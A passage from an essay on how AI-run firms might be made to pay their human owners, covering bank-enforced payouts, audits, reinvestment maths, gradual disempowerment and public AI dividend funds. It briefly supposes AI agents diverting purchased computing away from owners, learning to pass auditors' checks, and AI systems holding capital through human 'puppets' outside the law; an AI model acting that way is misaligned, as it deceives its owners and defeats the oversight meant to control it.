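The A-corp's digital permissions could be used to pay owners without relying on the manager. Arbel and colleagues describe a registry that records what each key can do, such as spending up to $10,000 or trading only in certain assets. A transaction beyond those limits would fail. They don't propose automatic dividends, but the registry could also record that a fixed share of every deposit belongs to the owners. The bank would transfer that share before the manager could spend it.

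For this to work, no key could be able to change the instruction. The manager's master key would therefore have to be weaker than the one Arbel and colleagues describe, which lets its holder spend the company's assets freely. They propose that businesses that fail to check an A-corp's credentials should share its liability, and a law could do the same to a bank that skipped the owners' transfer. The bank would be a much better enforcer than scattered shareholders, since it would see every deposit and have its own money at risk.

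But a bank can't tell how much of a deposit is profit. If it sends the owners 10% of all receipts, a shop that takes in 100 and spends 95 has only 90 left to cover its costs. At 3% the shop can cover its costs, but a software firm with receipts of 100 and costs of 40 pays its owners only 3 out of a profit of 60. The bank could send the owners a small share of each deposit during the year, and the firm could pay the rest once someone had calculated the profit. That would guarantee part of the payment, but the rest would still depend on the manager's accounts.

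The bank would also have to recognise which deposits are sales. Otherwise, if the firm borrows 1,000, a 3% transfer gives the owners 30 of the lender's money. If loans are exempt, the manager has a reason to describe sales as loans. The manager could also ask customers to pay a different company, or accept computing credits that never pass through the account.

### Outside audits

Every action an A-corp takes would be signed with a key, so an auditor could trace each purchase to the AI system that authorised it. Few human-run companies keep such complete records. These records would help auditors uncover payments to a related company or spending beyond an agent's permissions. They would help less with diverted capacity, because they would show that an agent bought a thousand hours of computing but little about how it used them.

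To find that out, an auditor would have to check the work itself. Pinter's model includes this kind of verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for software that doesn't work. The more an owner spends on verification, the less weight the agent's score carries in its decisions. In his three-equilibrium example, cutting that weight by about 13% would make it possible for agents to divert nothing, and cutting it by a little over 27% would eliminate the equilibria with heavy diversion. These cuts would have to happen across the economy, since one firm's audits can't change how much other firms' agents divert.

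He finds that people aren't always better off when all firms verify more. The firms produce more and compete harder for workers, and the higher wages make productive work less profitable, which offsets part of the reduction in diversion. The gain is clearer when firms move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification, because agents then divert less and useful output stays about the same.

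Owners may have little reason to pay for these checks. In the table, an agent that diverts 3% of capacity costs the owners 0.3 out of a payment of 54, so an audit that cost 1 would lose them money even if it stopped all the diversion. They would pay for it only if they feared something much worse or if a law required it. An agent might also learn what the auditor looks for and produce work that passes, which is the behaviour the audit should detect. Because no person could read millions of actions, the auditor would probably rely on AI too, perhaps the same model that runs the firm.

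## Would a payout rule on AI-run firms survive competition and politics?

A firm that must pay out profits competes with firms that can reinvest all of theirs. Suppose two AI-run firms each start at a value of 100 and earn 20% a year on their assets. One must pay out 90% of its profit, so it grows 2% a year. The other pays out nothing and grows 20% a year. After twenty years, the first firm is worth about 1.5 times its starting value and the second about 38 times.

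A rule that requires 3% of the firm's value each year costs much less growth.

| Payout rule | Growth a year | Value after 20 years | First year's payment | Payment in year 21 | Total paid in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 3,834 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% of value | 17% | 2,311 | 3 | 69 | 390 |
| 90% of profit | 2% | 149 | 18 | 27 | 437 |

Owners receive slightly more over the twenty years under the 90% rule, and they receive it earlier, which matters to anyone who needs the money now. But from the fifteenth year the 3% rule pays more each year, and it leaves owners with a stake more than 15 times as large.

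How much payouts slow a firm's growth depends heavily on its return. If both firms earned 8% instead of 20%, the firm that paid out nothing would end up four times as large as the one paying out 90%, not 26 times. Jensen thought payouts did the most good in firms with plenty of cash and few good projects. An AI-run firm earning 20% on new investment is close to the opposite case.

Returns that high would normally fall, because a firm that keeps buying machines eventually has too few workers to use them. Trammell and Patel (2025), an economist and a podcaster, argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that this would change once advanced AI lets machines replace workers, because capital could then keep accumulating without running short of labour. If they are right, firms that pay out would keep falling behind for much longer than they do today.

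### Putting the money back

Payout does not have to leave a firm short of money to invest, because its owners can use the payments to buy new shares. If the owners in the example put all 18 of their first payment back into the firm, it has its full 20 to invest and grows as fast as its rival. Its manager also has to persuade them to reinvest each time, which is the benefit Easterbrook saw in raising new capital.

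Tax weakens this reply. If the owners owe 20% on each payment, they can return only 14.4 of every 18 they receive, and the firm grows 16.4% a year. After twenty years it is 21 times its starting size instead of 38.

A government could offset the tax by treating these firms like property trusts. Suppose it taxes retained profit at 21% and exempts whatever a firm pays out. A firm that keeps all its profit then grows 15.8% a year and reaches 19 times its starting size. A firm that pays out 90% to pension funds that owe no tax and reinvest every payment grows 19.6% a year and reaches 36 times its starting size. If the owners instead owe 20% tax on dividends, the two firms grow at almost the same rate. But the exemption would cost the government most of its corporate tax on these firms, revenue it might badly need if AI were also reducing wages and the taxes on them.

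### Owners who need the money

The people a payout rule is meant to protect are often the least able to reinvest. A retiree who lives on her payments will spend them. The firm can still grow 20% a year by selling new shares to other people, but this reduces the fraction she owns. In the first year, the firm's value rises from 100 to 120. The buyers of the new shares own 18 of the 120, and she owns the other 102, or 85%. If this happens every year for twenty years, she ends up with 3.9% of the firm.

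Her stake is worth 149, the same as if the firm had stayed small, and her payments rise by 2% a year. But she has gone from owning the whole firm to owning a small fraction, which gives her almost no say in it. Under the 3% rule she would still own about 60%. Trammell and Patel expect something similar across the whole economy, with the descendants of the most patient AI investors ending up with almost everything.

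Even when firms can easily raise new capital, a high payout floor therefore gradually shifts ownership from people who live off the payouts to people who don't need the income. Beneficiaries who want to keep a say in these firms are probably better off with a floor set at a low percentage of a firm's value, provided someone honest can estimate that value.

### Firms beyond the rule's reach

A payout rule in company law binds only companies registered under that law, so a firm can try to escape it by registering elsewhere. Its owners may agree to the move if they want growth, and if they are scattered and weak, the manager may not need their agreement.

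Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey ways to share wealth in an economy where AI does most of the work. They expect capital owners to move their capital abroad if only one country taxes it heavily. One remedy they discuss is to base a firm's contribution on the share of its sales made in the country. A firm with 30% of its sales there would owe 30% of the full contribution wherever it was registered, and could avoid it only by giving up those customers. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, propose a similar test based on use and revenue.

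Applying the rule to foreign firms that sell locally works better for a levy than for a payout floor. A country can reasonably tax a foreign firm on its local sales, but it has less reason to require the firm to pay shareholders who live abroad. It could make payment to local shareholders a condition of selling there, though only a country with a large market could insist on this.

Some firms might have no human owners. Growiec and colleagues describe a "dual" economy in which AI systems accumulate their own computers and robots alongside those that people own. A payout floor on human-owned firms would then make AI systems' share of capital grow faster. Suppose people own 99% of all capital, AI systems own 1%, both earn 20% a year, and AI systems reinvest everything. If people receive 90% of their profits and spend it all, AI systems own half of all capital after about 28 years. If people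 instead take out and spend only 3% of their capital's value each year, it takes about 180 years.

The example assumes that the law allows such firms or fails to stop them. Arbel and colleagues propose an A-corp with human owners listed on a public register, and a state could refuse to recognise a company without such owners. But Growiec and colleagues point out that an AI system might operate through a human "puppet" or outside the law.

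### If states no longer need their citizens

A payout rule also lasts only if lawmakers keep it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's labour and consent. This dependence probably matters more than the influence people exert deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A state that needs skilled workers builds schools, one that needs taxpayers has to listen to them, and an army recruited from the population may refuse to fire on it.

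AI could weaken each of these ties without any AI system trying to take power. If AI does most of the work, profits from AI supply most of the tax revenue. If machines do the policing, the police are less likely to refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Such a state can ignore most of its citizens as long as it keeps the elite and the army loyal.

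Payouts may not replace wages as a source of influence, because beneficiaries receive them only while a court or legislature makes the firm pay. Kulveit and colleagues similarly warn that if people depend on a state to distribute AI wealth, solving their economic problem makes them more exposed to a political one, because the state then has economic power over them.

Alaska is a mild example of a government that doesn't need its residents' taxes. Its legislature relies far more on the Permanent Fund, and it has cut the dividend it pays residents. Norway's government still needs taxpayers for most of its budget, and it has kept to its rule limiting spending from its oil fund. Two cases can't establish a pattern, though, and Alaskans got much of the withheld money back as public services.

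A payout rule is most vulnerable when only its beneficiaries defend it. The rules that lasted mostly had stewards who gained from them or could not change them. People who live entirely on payouts can't strike and pay little tax that they could withhold. Suppose a rule makes ten firms pay $100 billion a year to 100 million people. Abolishing it would save each firm $10 billion a year and cost each person $1,000 a year. The firms can hire lobbyists, and few people would spend much time or money to protect $1,000.

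AI-run firms may not need to abolish a payout rule to weaken it. Growiec and colleagues predict that capital owners would lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their own revenue. If a payment rises only with prices while income from capital grows 10% a year after inflation, then after twenty years the payment's share of that income is 15% of what it was at the start. Recipients could still buy as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control less and less. They also describe an absolute form, in which AI firms outbid people for land and energy and even necessities become unaffordable. Linking payments to prices would protect people from that only if the price index kept up with the cost of what they had to buy.

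### Votes, courts and secure property

People who stop working still vote, which makes the outlook less bleak. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* accepts that cheap AI labour removes a major reason for states to serve their citizens, but expects established democracies to continue at least for a while. Retired people already offer employers no labour, and politicians are still very reluctant to cut their pensions. However, pensioners have the support of workers who hope to draw the same pensions later, and that support would disappear if nobody worked.

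The same essay raises the possibility that the world becomes so rich that even a little redistribution would help people a great deal. If average income rose tenfold and a payout rule paid only 26% of what it promised, as Alaska's did in 2025, its beneficiaries would still receive 2.6 times as much as a fully honoured rule would pay today. That would remove most worries about poverty, but it would not restore people's influence over the firms or the state.

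Courts might keep enforcing contracts and share ownership long after the politics had changed, since judges rarely reopen old property rights. *dos capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, points out that their forecast depends on unstated assumptions, including that the law will respect property claims of any size forever and that humans will remain the main holders of capital. Kulveit and colleagues note that states have seized property before.

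The best reply seems to me to be that AI-run firms would have their own reasons to want secure property. They would own data centres, sign contracts and lend to each other, and a court that ignored the claims of human shareholders might ignore theirs next. But a firm can want secure property and still oppose a payout floor. When Congress abolished the surtax on retained profits, it took nobody's shares. The firms' interest in property therefore protects people who own shares much better than people who rely on a law about dividends. Even so, shares in a firm that never pays anything are worth only what another buyer will give for them.

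The whole argument also assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption those scenarios share. In a model by Growiec and colleagues, if some essential tasks always need a person, those tasks become scarce and well paid, and labour keeps a substantial share of income. States would then still need workers and taxpayers, and many of the people defending a payout rule would also have jobs.

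### Universal basic capital

If ownership is safer than a promise of income, one answer is to give everyone shares, which economists call universal basic capital. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) use the term for a broad distribution of shares in AI companies, which would also insure people against uncertainty about how far AI will advance. In a version that Growiec and colleagues describe, large firms would have to transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Citizens would own the shares through the fund, and the firms' existing shareholders would pay because their stakes would shrink.

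Growiec and colleagues compare this with a basic income funded by a tax on capital. In their model, once AI does all essential work, giving everyone an equal share of half of all capital reduces income gaps by half. A 50% tax on capital income, shared equally, has the same effect. They prefer the shares because shares automatically gain value as the capital stock grows, while a legislature has to keep raising a basic income.

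The comparison counts all income from capital as income its owners can spend, so the equivalence would fail if managers kept the profits. A tax could still collect half of what they kept, but shareholders would receive nothing until the firm paid a dividend. Growiec and colleagues also argue that nobody should be able to sell or accumulate these shares, since otherwise the wealthy would soon buy most of them. Because holders couldn't raise cash by selling, universal basic capital would need a payout rule more than ordinary shareholding does.

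### Public funds that hold AI shares

A government could hold the shares itself. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, the blogger Cameron (2026) criticises Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 proposal for a 50% public stake, which would be worth about $7 trillion, in the major American AI companies. Sanders defends the idea by pointing to Norway and Alaska. President Trump has also taken government stakes in companies, including the chipmaker Intel.

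Under Norway's rule, the government could withdraw 3% of such a fund each year, or $210 billion. That is about $620 per American, roughly half of Alaska's 2026 dividend. But AI companies currently pay out little or nothing, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise most of the money, which would gradually reduce the public's stake.

Cameron objects that technology companies are unlike the industries that normally pay for such funds. Norway and Alaska put oil money into a wide mix of investments, while this fund would depend on a single industry. The government would also regulate companies whose profits it wanted. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. If so, the companies might welcome a public stake for reasons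 that have little to do with citizens' dividends.

In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund with a broader set of payers. According to Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall*, the fund would recover public costs, charge properly for scarce permissions, and take returns on public investment. It would also collect royalties or stakes when companies profit from publicly created data, and taxes on exceptional monopoly profits. Its dividends would go into savings accounts for young people. The idea may have an audience, since a King's College London poll found that only 7% of people in Britain expect companies and investors to share AI's benefits fairly. But Norway taxed oil that was already earning money, whereas much of the income of Byrne's fund would depend on what officials negotiated for each permit and contract.

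### Automation dividends

Other proposals would leave the shares with private owners and pay citizens from charges on automation. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, has governments cap the number of robots and AI chips, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues think firms would find the permit charge harder to evade than a tax on profits, because a firm must buy the permit before it can build anything. The governments that agreed on the cap could change it, and each would be tempted to issue extra permits.

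Whether the dividend lasts could depend on what the charge applies to. Growiec and colleagues find that revenue from a tax on the use of AI software, such as a fee per unit of text a model processes, would shrink towards nothing. Software is easy to copy, so over time most income would go to the owners of the hardware it runs on. A consumption tax would work until AI systems used much of the economy's output for their own purposes, because a firm that buys more computers with its profits isn't consuming anything.

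Syed and colleagues propose a Public Automation Wealth Fund. Firms would pay it a levy on the value their AI systems and robots add, and firms that receive large public grants, computing power or contracts would give it 1% to 5% of their shares. The fund would divide its returns among a citizens' dividend, insurance for displaced workers, education, and public services such as health care. A legislature short of money for hospitals could easily favour public services, as Alaska's legislature has.

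The levy would be hard to collect. Tax officials would have to work out how much of each task's value came from people and how much from machines. The rate would then go up or down based on nine factors, with reductions for training workers, raising their productivity or creating new kinds of jobs. These reductions reward useful things, but firms could also use them to pay less by describing their work differently.

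### Pledges by AI companies

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. The stake would be worth $100 billion at the $2 trillion value that reports have mentioned for the company's stock market listing. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) lists large donations to charities and "direct distributions to specific populations" as possible uses. In the Reuters report *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, Sultan and Shah put the total share of the company that would serve public purposes at roughly 20%.

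The board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a starting level, but it doesn't have to. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that the company had not explained how it would calculate these steps. If each step is 50% above the last one, a tenfold rise in value contains five full steps, and the fund could reach 15%. If each step is 50% of the starting value, the same rise contains eighteen, and the fund could reach 41%.

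This is a pledge of ownership without a payout rule. The fund would be a company that Anthropic owns, and the announcement sets no schedule for giving money away. Anthropic chose not to make it a charity so that it could combine different kinds of giving, which also means the 5% minimum payout for private foundations would not apply. A distributor under the windfall clause could sue for a fixed sum, but nobody has a comparable claim on this fund. Anthropic promised more details about the fund's governance, which could still add a minimum payment or an independent board.

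Elon Musk said the same month that he intends to give "every kid in America" one share in SpaceX, his space and AI company, in 2027 (Mint's *Safety net cue*).

The table compares who would control each scheme.

| Proposal | Who would own the shares | Who would pay | Who could change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Citizens, through a public fund | Existing shareholders of large firms | Legislature |
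| Sanders's fund | US government | Probably AI companies' existing shareholders | Congress |
| National AI Dividend Fund | UK public fund, where it takes stakes | Firms that use public assets or earn monopoly profits | Parliament |
| Compute and robot permits | Private shareholders, as now | Firms that build AI hardware | Governments that set the cap |
| Public Automation Wealth Fund | Public fund, for 1–5% of some firms | Firms that automate or receive public support | Legislature |
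| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic, through a subsidiary | Anthropic's stockholders | Apparently Anthropic's board |
| Musk's gift | Each child | Musk or SpaceX | Musk, until he hands over the shares |

All the public schemes depend on a legislature or government continuing to care about the recipients, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it will. Musk's gift is the only one whose giver would lose control of it completely, because neither a legislature nor a board could quietly cut the amount once a child owned the share. But one share is a tiny stake, SpaceX would have no duty to pay a dividend on it, and many families would probably sell.
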